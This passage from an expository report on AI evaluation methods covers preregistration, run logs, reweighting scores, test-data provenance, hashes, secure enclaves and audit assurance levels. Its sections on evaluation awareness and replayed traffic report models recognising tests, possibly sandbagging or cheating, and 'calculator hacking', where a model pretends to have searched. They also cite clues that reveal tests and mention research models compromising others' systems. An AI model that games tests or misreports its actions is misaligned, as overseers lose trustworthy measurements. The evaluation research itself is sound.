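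A fingerprint cannot show that nobody ran the test before writing the plan. This is a bigger problem with AI than with medical trials, because a released model can answer the same questions thousands of times at little cost. A dishonest auditor could try ten samples, register the best one, and then pretend to run the test for the first time. An auditor could also register several plans and mention only one, or write a plan so vague that almost any result would fit it.

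Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, suggest that researchers limit manipulation by committing to a test on a model that does not exist yet. Researchers register their plan and a rule for which future models qualify, then run the test on the first qualifying model released. Thomas and colleagues tried this on two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI. The researchers presumed that none were. They used 11 set-ups on 20 models and looked for combinations that gave a false result. In about 73% of those cases, the same set-up did not give a false result on the next model, but in the rest it did. They also preregistered this experiment, and 6 of 7 misleading set-ups no longer gave a false result on the first new model.

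An agency that needs to know about its current chatbot can't wait for the next model, but it could wait for the next month's questions. The benefits auditor could register a plan in September to test the chatbot on a random sample from October's logs, with the developer agreeing not to change the chatbot in the meantime. Nobody could try those questions in advance because applicants would not have asked them yet.

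### Run logs

A run log lists every test that an evaluator starts, including failed and abandoned ones. A log of the ten samples would need only ten lines, each giving the date, the questions, the chatbot's version, the settings, the purpose and the score. The official could also use the log to average all ten scores. Singh and colleagues were in effect asking for a public run log when they recommended that Arena permanently publish the score of every version submitted.

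Evaluators usually keep their own logs, so they can leave out a run, use another account, or relabel a disappointing final run as debugging. It is safer if someone else also keeps a record. For example, the benefits developer's server could log every question the auditor sends, and a regulator could compare the two logs. The comparison wouldn't work if the developer and auditor were colluding, or if the developer had tested the chatbot privately before the audit began.

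Automation makes logs easier to keep but also more necessary. Thomas and colleagues cite findings that AI systems built to do research often search for a favourable analysis without being told to. An auditor who delegates testing to AI agents therefore needs to log the agents' discarded attempts too.

Existing reporting systems cover little of this. Ghosh and colleagues include run logging and pilot tests in their framework for a good report, but their software does not directly record pilot runs or commitments made before testing. A card can instead link to separate systems that do, such as preregistration sites.

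### Rules for including tests and reasons for leaving them out

Evaluators can also state in advance a rule for choosing which tests to report. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) used such a rule to choose some of its benchmarks. The researchers listed the benchmarks in the main results of five developers' release reports and kept those that appeared in at least two. Readers can apply the same rule to check whether a benchmark is missing.

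A rule chosen after the results are in offers little protection against selective reporting, because there are usually several reasonable rules and an evaluator can pick one that excludes a test with unwelcome results. This rule also depends on what developers decided to publish, so if most of them stop reporting a benchmark, it drops off the list whatever their reasons.

The reasons for a missing score are often hard to work out. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no reported scores for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5 on MMLU or MATH-500. Several leading models already score above 90 on MMLU, so it no longer separates them well, and dropping it makes sense. But the researchers warn that cost or marketing could also explain a missing score. A short explanation from the developer would help, especially if it said whether the test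 was never run or was run and left out. Readers would still have to trust the explanation unless a run log supported it.

### Exploratory testing

Evaluators can still run tests they did not plan. Trying different prompts is often a legitimate part of designing a test, as Vaccaro notes, and people looking for dangerous failures have to follow up anything suspicious. She asks researchers to label planned tests as confirmatory and the rest as exploratory, because a pattern someone noticed while searching is weaker evidence than one they predicted.

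For example, the benefits auditor might try 30 unplanned questions about relatives who move in and find that the chatbot gets 20 of them wrong. The auditor should tell the agency immediately, since 20 wrong answers are a problem however they were found. But it should not report a 67% error rate for household questions, because it may have kept asking about the kinds of cases the chatbot was getting wrong. To estimate the rate, the auditor could register a plan and draw a random sample of household questions from the next month's logs.

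## The difference between test conditions and real use

A preregistered test on fresh, randomly drawn questions leaves little room for contamination or cherry-picking. The result can still mislead the agency if people use the benefits chatbot under different conditions. External validity is the extent to which a test result holds in real use, and it depends on which use is meant. The 55% score on questions from the logs could be a good guide to the chatbot's performance on the agency's website but a poor guide to its performance on a helpline where caseworkers type the questions.

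### Conditions to record

The benefits auditor's record gives the sampling frame and month for the log questions. New York City's rule on hiring tools makes a similar but broader distinction, between historical data and test data. To judge whether the 55% applies to the website, the official would also need to know who the users were and exactly what the auditor tested. The table adds these entries, with invented examples of how real use might differ.

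| Entry | Benefits audit | How real use might differ |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling frame | All 9,400 questions from June 2026 | People who phoned the agency instead may start using the chatbot |
| Period | June 2026 | A rule change prompts new questions |
| Users | Members of the public on the website | Caseworkers use technical terms |
| Languages | English, the only language on offer in June | The agency adds Spanish |
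| Version | The chatbot on the website in September 2026 | The developer replaces the underlying model |
| Tools | Search of the agency's manual switched on | The search fails or returns an old page |
| Safeguards | Website filter switched off | The filter blocks some answers, right or wrong |

Auditors can have good reasons to test under artificial conditions. The GPT-6 Astra system card reports safety tests that OpenAI ran without system-level safeguards to find out whether the model's own behaviour was safe. Users would probably see fewer harmful answers than those tests suggest. Readers can account for this difference only because OpenAI disclosed that the safeguards were absent.

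The length of a task matters too. After incidents with a model that worked on long tasks, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and wrote new tests based on the failures it had seen. It concluded that a test is most useful when it reflects both the mix of real tasks and their length. A test of single questions would miss a mistake that the benefits chatbot makes only after an applicant corrects it twice.

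### Reweighting a score

If the mix of questions in real use differs from the mix in the test, a reader can sometimes correct for the difference with simple arithmetic. Suppose the auditor sorts the 200 log questions into short ones, which ask for a single fact such as an income limit, and multi-part ones, which combine several facts about a household. In October the agency puts answers to the most common short questions on its home page. By November, most people who still use the chatbot have multi-part questions.

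| Type | Test questions | Right answers | Accuracy | Share of the test | Share of use in November |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 120 | 90 | 75% | 60% | 30% |
| Multi-part | 80 | 20 | 25% | 40% | 70% |

The expected accuracy in use is the sum, over all question types, of each type's share in use multiplied by the accuracy on that type:

expected accuracy in use = Σ (share in use × accuracy)

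With the test's shares, the formula gives 0.6 × 75% + 0.4 × 25% = 55%. With November's shares, it gives 0.3 × 75% + 0.7 × 25% = 40%. The margin of error is about seven points, so the true figure is probably between 33% and 47%. The people who still use the chatbot now get more wrong answers than right ones, even though it hasn't become worse at either type of question.

To do this sum, a reader needs the number of test questions of each type, the number of right answers for each, and a definition of the types clear enough for someone else to sort questions the same way. The auditor has all of this. The share of each type in real use has to come from the developer or the agency, whichever holds the current logs. None of this requires publishing the questions, and the agency could repeat the calculation every month without paying for another test. The 55% alone is not enough, because a chatbot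 that got 55% of both types right would have the same overall score, but the change in traffic would not affect its score.

Reweighting assumes that accuracy on each question type is the same in use as in the test. This may be wrong, since November's multi-part questions could be harder than June's. Finer categories help, but each contains fewer test questions, so its margin of error is wider.

Reweighting fails for question types that nobody tested, because there is no accuracy to put into the formula. Suppose the agency adds Spanish, and a fifth of all questions are soon in that language. If the chatbot gets 40% of the English questions right, its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 32%, if every Spanish answer is wrong, to 52%, if every one is right. Leaving Spanish out of the sum means assuming that the chatbot does equally well in both languages. Reweighting also can't account for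 the log questions that the auditor dropped because they lacked necessary facts, since those weren't tested either.

### An older case from hospitals

This problem existed before chatbots. In 2018 the health-software company Epic released a model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Researchers usually judge such a model by its AUC, which is the chance that it gives a higher risk score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random one who does not. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside validations of Epic's model found AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss, to 0.83.

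*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests several reasons for the gap between Epic's own results and those of outsiders. The model used antibiotics as a predictor, and a doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection. Epic had also compared the predictions with non-clinical outcome labels, and the model generalised poorly to other hospitals. A hospital deciding whether to buy the model would have wanted to know which patients Epic had tested it on and how Epic had decided which of them had sepsis.

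Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that the first version used the same fixed coefficients everywhere. Hospitals instead train the second version on their own data. Wong and colleagues tested both at four US health systems, on 227,091 hospital visits. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 and the old one's from 0.65 to 0.84. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86 from three sites of its own, so this time the developer's figures matched the independent results fairly well.

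The results varied between sites. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to raise an alert at a risk score of 14 and another at 37, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts. At those thresholds, between 13% and 26% of the patients who triggered an alert had sepsis. The researchers followed Epic's advice to disregard scores from the first hour if no blood count was available. This excluded between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, so the AUCs don't apply to those patients.

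### People using chatbots for medical decisions

A chatbot that can produce the right answer may still fail to help the person using it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured this in a randomised experiment with 1,298 people in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday health problems and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions relevant to each scenario. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Each group gave 600 responses.

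The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the three models and ran a version of the experiment in which a language model played the patient.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated users with the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People with the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |
| Control group | Significantly better than people with the models | No significant difference from people with the models |

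The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher in the control group than among people who used a model. Tested alone, each model named a relevant condition in at least 90.8% of cases. In conversation with people, the models did so in only 66% to 73%, and many participants then left the right suggestion out of their final answers. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16, the opening message gave only part of the necessary information. The models also made mistakes. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

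Neither medical exam questions nor simulated users, the usual substitutes for human testing, predicted these failures. On 236 exam questions about the same conditions, models sometimes scored above 80% where people using them scored below 20%. The simulated users did better than real people and were far too consistent. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right course of action either every time or never. Across scenarios, their scores for choosing a course of action were weakly related to real people's scores, and their scores for identifying conditions were unrelated. These results are a reason for caution about tests in which a language model plays the user, as well as about machine-written test items.

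The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, so the three models are now old. Newer ones are much more capable and may be better at asking for missing details. Participants were also imagining an illness and may have been less careful than someone in pain. Bean and colleagues preregistered the human experiment but added the model-only comparisons later. Still, the gap between 94.9% and less than 34.5% is so large that it would be unwise to assume newer models have closed it until someone tests them with people.

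For the benefits chatbot, even the reweighted 40% measures only how often the chatbot answers correctly. A woman whose brother has moved in may get a correct answer about household income and still fill in the form wrongly. To measure how often applicants make the right decisions, the auditor would have to watch real applicants use the chatbot. The record should therefore state whether the test messages came from applicants, a language model, or a tester who pasted in every relevant fact at once.

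### Evaluation awareness

A model may also behave differently in a test because it can tell the test from real use, an ability called evaluation awareness. In an alignment test, an aware model may behave better than it would with users, or worse because it assumes its actions have no consequences. In a test of ability, it may deliberately underperform or look for a way to cheat.

Some of the clues that a model is being tested are in the format, such as exam-style wording. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) notes that models can also recall well-known benchmarks from their training data. Contamination may therefore let a model recognize a test as well as know the answers.

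Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, showed them to each model, and asked up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether the conversation served a real need. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, well above chance. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, and in each of the three commercial families the newest model beat the older ones. The choice of questions and of real conversations affected the results, sometimes enough to change the ranking of models.

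Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on what models would notice without a prompt. This limit holds only if the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked. Researchers who can inspect a model's internal workings don't need to rely on its answers. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that internal signals distinguished test prompts from real ones in all six models studied.

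Developers' own reports suggest that models are increasingly aware of being tested. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being in a test significantly more often than earlier models. It warned that the larger Claude Mythos 5 did not always put its awareness into words. The most recent figure is for Claude Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports that Anthropic found signs of awareness in 43% of the transcripts from its automated behaviour audits, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Forkast reports that the independent evaluator Apollo Research found awareness in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort. The Anthropic and Apollo figures come from different tests, so they can't show which company's model is more aware.

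The size of awareness's effect on results is less clear. Anthropic's 43% figure includes only transcripts in which internal signals linked the awareness to a concrete choice by the model. But cheema complains that the system card gives almost no information on whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. The criticism is fair, because readers need to know the direction of the effect at least as much as its frequency to adjust their confidence in the audit.

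OpenAI states that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests, but *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models' statements that they were in a test had little effect on their behaviour. It also cites work showing that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. A high rate of awareness is therefore a reason to doubt a result, but it doesn't prove that the result is wrong.

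Some evaluators have decided that they can't interpret the results at all. Anthropic withheld full results from three families of extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had often said that it recognised the tests, and Anthropic expected that it also recognised them when it said nothing (quoted in Willison, 2025). Dropping only the transcripts in which the model mentioned a test would therefore not have solved the problem. More recently, according to *A Calibrated Instrument*, an outside evaluator declined to assess the alignment of a model that appeared to recognise the evaluation. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as one limitation of its analysis the possibility that awareness is more common than the company believes.

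Whether a chatbot detects that it is being tested may matter less for factual questions about benefits, since detecting a test can't supply rules it lacks. The chatbot could still be more cautious than usual and send more people to a caseworker.

### Tests drawn from real traffic

Evaluators can make tests more realistic by building them from real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this before it releases a model. The researchers randomly sample recent conversations with the previous model, remove identifying details and cut each conversation off after a message from the user. The new model writes the next reply. Another model then grades the replies for 20 kinds of bad behaviour, and the rate of each kind serves as a forecast of how often the new model will show it in real use. After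 the release, the researchers grade real conversations the same way to check the forecasts.

Replayed conversations are much harder to recognise as tests than traditional evaluations are. When asked to classify transcripts, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.12% of replayed conversations as tests, close to the 5.38% for real ones. It labelled between 98.9% and 100% of traditional evaluations as tests, including public benchmarks and OpenAI's private ones. The model seemed to rely mainly on obvious clues, such as a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py".

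The forecasts were useful but uneven. Williams and colleagues compared replay with OpenAI's usual tests, which use deliberately difficult conversations, for GPT-5.4 and its predecessors. They looked at 13 cases where the rate of a behaviour covered by both methods changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the usual tests predicted 7. But for GPT-5.4, replay did not beat a simple forecast that every rate would stay the same, as the researchers had predicted it would in their preregistration. Many rates had barely changed.

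The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. The researchers traced most of their largest errors to differences between the test set-up and the live product, and estimated that without these differences no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. A provenance record that described perfectly where the conversations came from but left out the tools would have missed the main cause of the calculator hacking error.

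Tools are a bigger obstacle for agents, which may open files or send requests hundreds of times in one task. To avoid letting an untested model do this on live systems, OpenAI had another language model imitate the tools' responses. When the imitating model had access to the original conversation, a copy of the code and records of past tool use, a model asked to pick out the real transcript did no better than chance. OpenAI later used more than 54,000 of its staff's coding tasks in a simulation for GPT-6 Astra, which received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

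Privacy limits what developers can replay. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data for improving models. They left out temporary chats and business accounts for the main study, and for technical reasons they also left out conversations with attached files. Their forecasts therefore apply best to the remaining traffic. People who opt out may well ask about more sensitive matters. The benefits audit has a similar gap, because the auditor dropped 15 log questions whose personal details it could not remove. Questions about who lives in a household are likely to contain such details, and they may also be among the hardest.

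Developers usually can't share private conversations with outside evaluators, who can replay public ones instead. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested this with WildChat, which gave rough but useful forecasts overall. But for six kinds of misbehaviour connected with agents, such as lying about tools, the forecast errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. About two-thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations had no more than two user messages, so they contain little that resembles an agent's work.

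Replay is also a poor way to look for very rare failures. A disaster that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of a million. Evaluators still need invented scenarios for those cases, even though models can more easily recognise them as tests.

A model may recognise a test even when the questions come from real users. Suppose the benefits auditor sends all 200 log questions in one afternoon, numbered, from a single account, with an instruction to answer in one sentence. The auditor could truthfully record that members of the public wrote the questions in June 2026 and that the sample was random, but the chatbot might still recognise a test from the numbering and the instruction. Models can also mistake real use for a test. GPT-5.2 did so in about one in 20 genuine conversations, mostly when people were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.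 Recognition depends on the model and on everything it receives along with the question, so two audits could have identical records of origin even if only one was recognised as a test.

The auditor has to measure separately whether the chatbot recognises a test. Li and colleagues recommend publishing an awareness score next to each test result. The benefits auditor could also send the same questions through the public website, spread over several weeks among ordinary traffic, and compare the answers with the audit's. If the chatbot refers many more people to a caseworker in one setting, something about the set-up is affecting its behaviour, even if the chatbot never mentions a test.

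## How an auditor can check a provenance record

Several entries in the benefits chatbot's provenance record depend on the developer's word. The developer supplied the June logs and said that it did not train the chatbot on them, and it has the most to gain from a high score. With the most advanced models, outsiders may have little else to go on. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz discusses recent reports by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their research models had compromised other organisations' systems. He points out that nobody outside the labs could have discovered, reproduced or verified what had happened.

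### How financial auditors treat a company's own records

Financial auditors have the same problem, because they work largely from records the audited company keeps. In the US, auditors of listed companies follow *AS 1105*, a standard on audit evidence from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Before relying on information the company produced, such as a list of unpaid invoices, they must test its accuracy and completeness, or test the company's controls over both. They must also judge whether the information is precise and detailed enough for the audit.

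An auditor can test a list for accuracy by picking an entry and looking for the invoice behind it, and for completeness by picking an invoice from the files and looking for it on the list. Every entry can be genuine even if half of the invoices are missing from the list.

A newer paragraph covers information that a company received from someone else and passes on in electronic form, such as a customer's purchase order. Auditors have to find out where it came from and what the company did to it, then test it for changes or test the company's controls. Chat logs are similar, since applicants write the questions but the auditor gets them from the developer's servers. The paragraph applies to financial years beginning on or after December 15, 2025. PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025) relaxes it by letting auditors skip the testing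 if they conclude that there is no more than a remote possibility of a change that would make the information unreliable. Someone auditing an AI system could rarely justify that conclusion for chat logs unless someone had already examined how the developer stores and filters them.

According to the PCAOB, asking a company's staff does not provide enough evidence by itself, so the benefits auditor should not rely only on the developer's statement about training. It could ask for the list of training data sources and the code that assembled them, or run its own search of the data. More evidence of the same kind also can't make up for poor quality, so a second manager repeating the statement would add little.

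Confirmation is harder to use for provenance records than for financial ones. A financial auditor can ask a bank or a customer whether a balance is right. The benefits auditor usually can't ask the applicants, who may be anonymous, and nobody else may have a copy of their conversations. The auditor could compare the developer's figure of 9,400 questions with the agency's web statistics or the bills from the company that hosts the chatbot, which would help to confirm the number of questions but not their content.

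Financial auditors work under an inspector, and they still make mistakes with company data. In the PCAOB's inspections for 2021 and 2022, 17% of the deficiencies concerned insufficient testing of the accuracy and completeness of data, or of the controls over it. The main lesson of Radical Compliance's *PCAOB Alert on Company-Produced Evidence* is that auditors must understand where the data came from. AI auditors have no comparable inspector, though Brundage and colleagues recommend creating one.

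### Tracing entries to their source

The simplest check is to pick some entries from the record and look for the originals. For a question from the logs, the auditor would search the server's raw log for the same wording on the recorded date. For a benchmark question, the auditor would search the legal clinic's original file, and for a machine-written question, the saved output of the model that generated it. A match shows that the entry agrees with its source, but not that the source is genuine or that the record is complete.

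An auditor does not have to trace every entry. Suppose that 5% of the entries are false and the auditor checks 60 at random. Each one has a 95% chance of being sound, so the chance of finding at least one false entry is:

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%

More generally, if a share p of the entries is false, n checks find at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Share of false entries | Chance that 60 checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
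|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 2% | 70% | 149 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 10% | 99.8% | 29 |

If an auditor checks 60 entries chosen at random and all are sound, the auditor can be about 95% confident that no more than 5% of the record is false. If one is false, the share of false entries in the whole record could be anywhere from well under 1% to about 9%, so the auditor should check more. These figures hardly depend on the length of the record, unless it is short. At ten minutes each, 60 checks would take ten hours, which is a small part of most audits.

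The formula assumes that the auditor recognises every false entry it checks. If fabricated conversations pass inspection half the time, the chance of catching at least one in 60 checks drops from 95% to 78%.

False entries may also be concentrated in one part of the record. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 questions are from logs, and that the only false entries are for 10 of those 200. A random sample of 60 from all 1,000 questions would include a false entry less than half of the time, but a random sample of 60 from the log questions would include one 97% of the time. The auditor should therefore sample each source separately and check the logs most thoroughly, because the official relies on them most.

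The auditor can also check entries that look suspicious, such as 20 questions with the same timestamp. Financial auditors do this too, but under AS 1105 they can't project the results onto the rest of the records. If 8 of the 20 entries turn out to be false, the auditor has found a serious problem but can't conclude that 40% of the record is false.

### Drawing a fresh sample

Tracing starts from the record, so it can't reveal questions that someone left out of it. To find those, the auditor has to start from the logs, draw some of the June conversations at random, and check whether the record accounts for each one as a test question, a question not selected, or an exclusion with a reason.

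An auditor can also use a fresh sample to test questions that somebody else selected. Suppose the developer sends the auditor 200 questions from the chatbot's logs and describes them as random, and the chatbot gets 70% of them right. The auditor then draws its own 200 from the same month's logs, and the chatbot gets 55% right. If both samples were random, a gap of 15 points or more would occur less than once in 500 tries. The auditor could not tell whether the developer cheated or only filtered out messy conversations, but it would know not to use the 70% figure.

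A smaller gap would not clear the developer. Researchers have shown that a sample supplied by the audited party can look representative when it is not. The auditor should therefore set the sampling rule, generate the random numbers and draw the questions from the full log, rather than rely on inspecting a supplied sample for signs of bias.

If the developer deleted 2,000 awkward conversations from the log before giving the auditor access, a fresh sample will miss them. The auditor might detect the deletion by comparing the log with outside counts, or with a copy or fingerprint of the log from before the audit began.

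### Publishing a hash before the test

Some researchers record a digital fingerprint, called a hash, of a preregistered plan. A program computes this short string of characters from a file of any size. With a sound method, nobody can feasibly work out the file from the hash or construct a different file with the same hash.

The benefits auditor could put its 1,000 questions, the reference answers and the marking rules into one file and publish the file's hash, with a date, before testing the chatbot. After the test, it could give the file to someone entitled to see it, such as a regulator, who would recompute the hash. If the two hashes match, nobody has changed the file since that date, so the auditor could not have dropped 50 "unclear" questions after the chatbot failed them.

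The hash does not show where the questions came from or whether the answers are right. As with a preregistered plan, the auditor may also have tried the questions beforehand, or published several hashes and mentioned only one. A public register of all of each auditor's hashes would make unmentioned ones easy to spot.

Auditors can hash each question separately, so they can later reveal one and show that it was in the set without revealing the others. But the developer of the benefits chatbot has the logs, so it could hash all 9,400 June questions, compare the results with the published hashes and identify the 200 in the test. To prevent this, auditors add a different long random string to each question before hashing it and keep that string secret until they reveal the question.

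Developers can also commit to a file by publishing its hash. If the developer published a hash of the complete June log on July 1, before anyone had arranged an audit, the auditor could check in September that it had received the same file. The two could then base the random draw on numbers that nobody could have known in July, such as the results of a later public lottery, so that neither could steer the selection. An ordinary computer can hash a file of this size in a moment. But the hash can't show whether the log was already incomplete on July 1.

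### Leaving the questions with a third party

A hash lets an auditor check that a test hasn't changed, but it doesn't control who sees the test. To control that, evaluators can leave the questions with a custodian, an organisation that stores them and records who has had access. MLCommons, an industry consortium, keeps a reserve of prompts for its AILuminate safety benchmark that no model has ever processed. If a custodian's access records are complete, they are good evidence that a developer had not seen the questions before the test, but they don't show that the questions are good.

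Custody offers much less protection once evaluators send the questions to the developer's servers. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers often agree by contract not to store the questions, but that evaluators have to trust them to comply, and that even an honest developer could accidentally leak some into later training data.

A custodian also needs to be independent of the developer, as the dispute over FrontierMath showed. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets conditions for outside evaluators that would also suit custodians. AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators or have other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on the findings.

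### Running the test in secure hardware

A secure enclave is a protected environment on a computer chip. The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, so even the owner of the computer can't read it. Trask and colleagues used enclaves to test a private model on private questions without either side seeing the other's material. In outline, the procedure works like this:

1. One party rents a machine with an enclave and loads the software for the test.
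2. The chip hashes the software it is running and signs the result with a secret key that only that chip has. The manufacturer vouches for the key.
3. Each party compares the signed hash with the hash of the software it has agreed to. If they match, the developer sends in its model and the evaluator sends in its questions.
4. Each party reviews the other's code, some of which may be hidden, and approves the run.
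5. The enclave runs the test, sends the results to the agreed recipients and shuts down.

Hidden code could copy the questions and send them out. The proposed solution is to let this code call only functions on an approved list, none of which can send data over a network.

The signed hash is strong evidence that the agreed software ran. The encryption keeps the questions private unless the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer work together to break it, or someone finds a flaw in the hardware or software. But neither shows whether the questions are biased. The enclave also hides the model from the evaluator, who needs another way to check that the public uses the same version.

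A small trial in 2024 used the old model GPT-2 and five rows of a public biology dataset. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced the first test with confidential material on both sides, in which outsiders tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators were AVERI, an auditing institute where Brundage works, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. AVERI used prompts from the MLCommons reserve, and the Singapore institute used its own. OpenMined wrote the software that coordinated the test.

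Isaac and colleagues write that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", but the technical paper qualifies this claim. Rewriting Google's code to use only open-source functions would have taken too much work, so nobody outside the company could inspect or restrict all of it, a limitation AVERI knew about and accepted. Outsiders also could not fully rebuild the operating system to confirm its hash, and Google's own services signed and verified the report the evaluators relied on. The design is meant to protect users from an untrustworthy cloud provider, but in the pilot the cloud provider also owned the model. An evaluator who suspected Google of wanting to read the prompts would still have had to trust it on several points. Everyone who wrote the paper worked for a participating organisation, so an outside review would be useful.

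Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at less than 5%, which seems manageable, though the figure comes from a 2023 post by the chipmaker NVIDIA and not from the pilot. They found that the main bottleneck was legal agreements, code review and coordination between people. The pilot used a single graphics chip, but the largest models would need many enclaves working together.

In the benefits audit, an enclave would protect the 400 machine-written questions and any new ones the legal clinic supplies, but it would do little to protect the log questions, because the developer already has them.

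### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. For example, the developer could publish a hash of its training data and then prove that none of the 1,000 test questions appears word for word in the data behind that hash. The auditor could verify the proof without seeing the training data and, unlike with the enclave method, without trusting a chip manufacturer.

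The proof covers only its exact statement, so a proof about exact wording does not rule out paraphrases. It also doesn't show that the developer trained the chatbot on the data it hashed, unless the proof covers the training as well. A proof doesn't by itself show that the data is real, because a developer could invent a month of chat logs and still prove true statements about them.

The other obstacle is the computation and operating effort these methods require. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, expect that both secure enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs will have to handle large computations more efficiently and be easier to operate before people can use them reliably at scale. Proving something about a short file takes far less computation than proving how a large model was trained. The first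 practical use in an audit may therefore be modest, such as showing that 200 questions came from a committed log of 9,400 without exposing what the other applicants wrote.

### Assurance levels and access

Most of these methods require the developer's cooperation. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much checking supports an audit's conclusions. They designed the levels for audits of companies that build the most capable models and describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

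| Level | Time and rough cost | What auditors can detect | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and actual practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Careless safety practices; cherry-picked results | Problems in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
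| AAL-3, high | Several years; possibly several million dollars a year | Most concealment; major training runs that the company did not disclose | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; possibly several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading detection |

At AAL-1, auditors largely accept what the company tells them, so they would copy its account of the test data into their report. At AAL-2, they rerun a sample of the company's tests and see samples of its training and testing logs. They also compare the model they are auditing with the one the public uses, which would fill one of the gaps that an enclave leaves. But they assume that the samples are representative and that the company is not deceiving them. These assumptions are safer if the auditors choose the samples,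 and AAL-2 would be more useful if it required them to.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they want auditors to draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors do.

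Access has since become easier to get, at least formally. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a September commitment by leading AI companies to give outside evaluators access similar to employees'. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of what the company's chief executive promised.

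Even full access would only be a start, a point made in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). An auditor may have a password for the log server and never draw a sample from it. Apollo Research proposes that embedded evaluators try to verify or falsify developers' specific safety claims, and this approach would suit claims about test data well. For example, an auditor can test the claim "The 200 questions are a random sample of June's logs" in a few days.

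The open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum also calls on evaluators to be transparent about their methods, their findings and the nature of their access. The benefits auditor could satisfy part of this by reporting that it had full access to the June logs. The official would find it more helpful to read that the auditor picked 60 of the 200 log questions at random, found the original conversation for 59, and could not find the other.

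## Disclosure rules for general-purpose and frontier models

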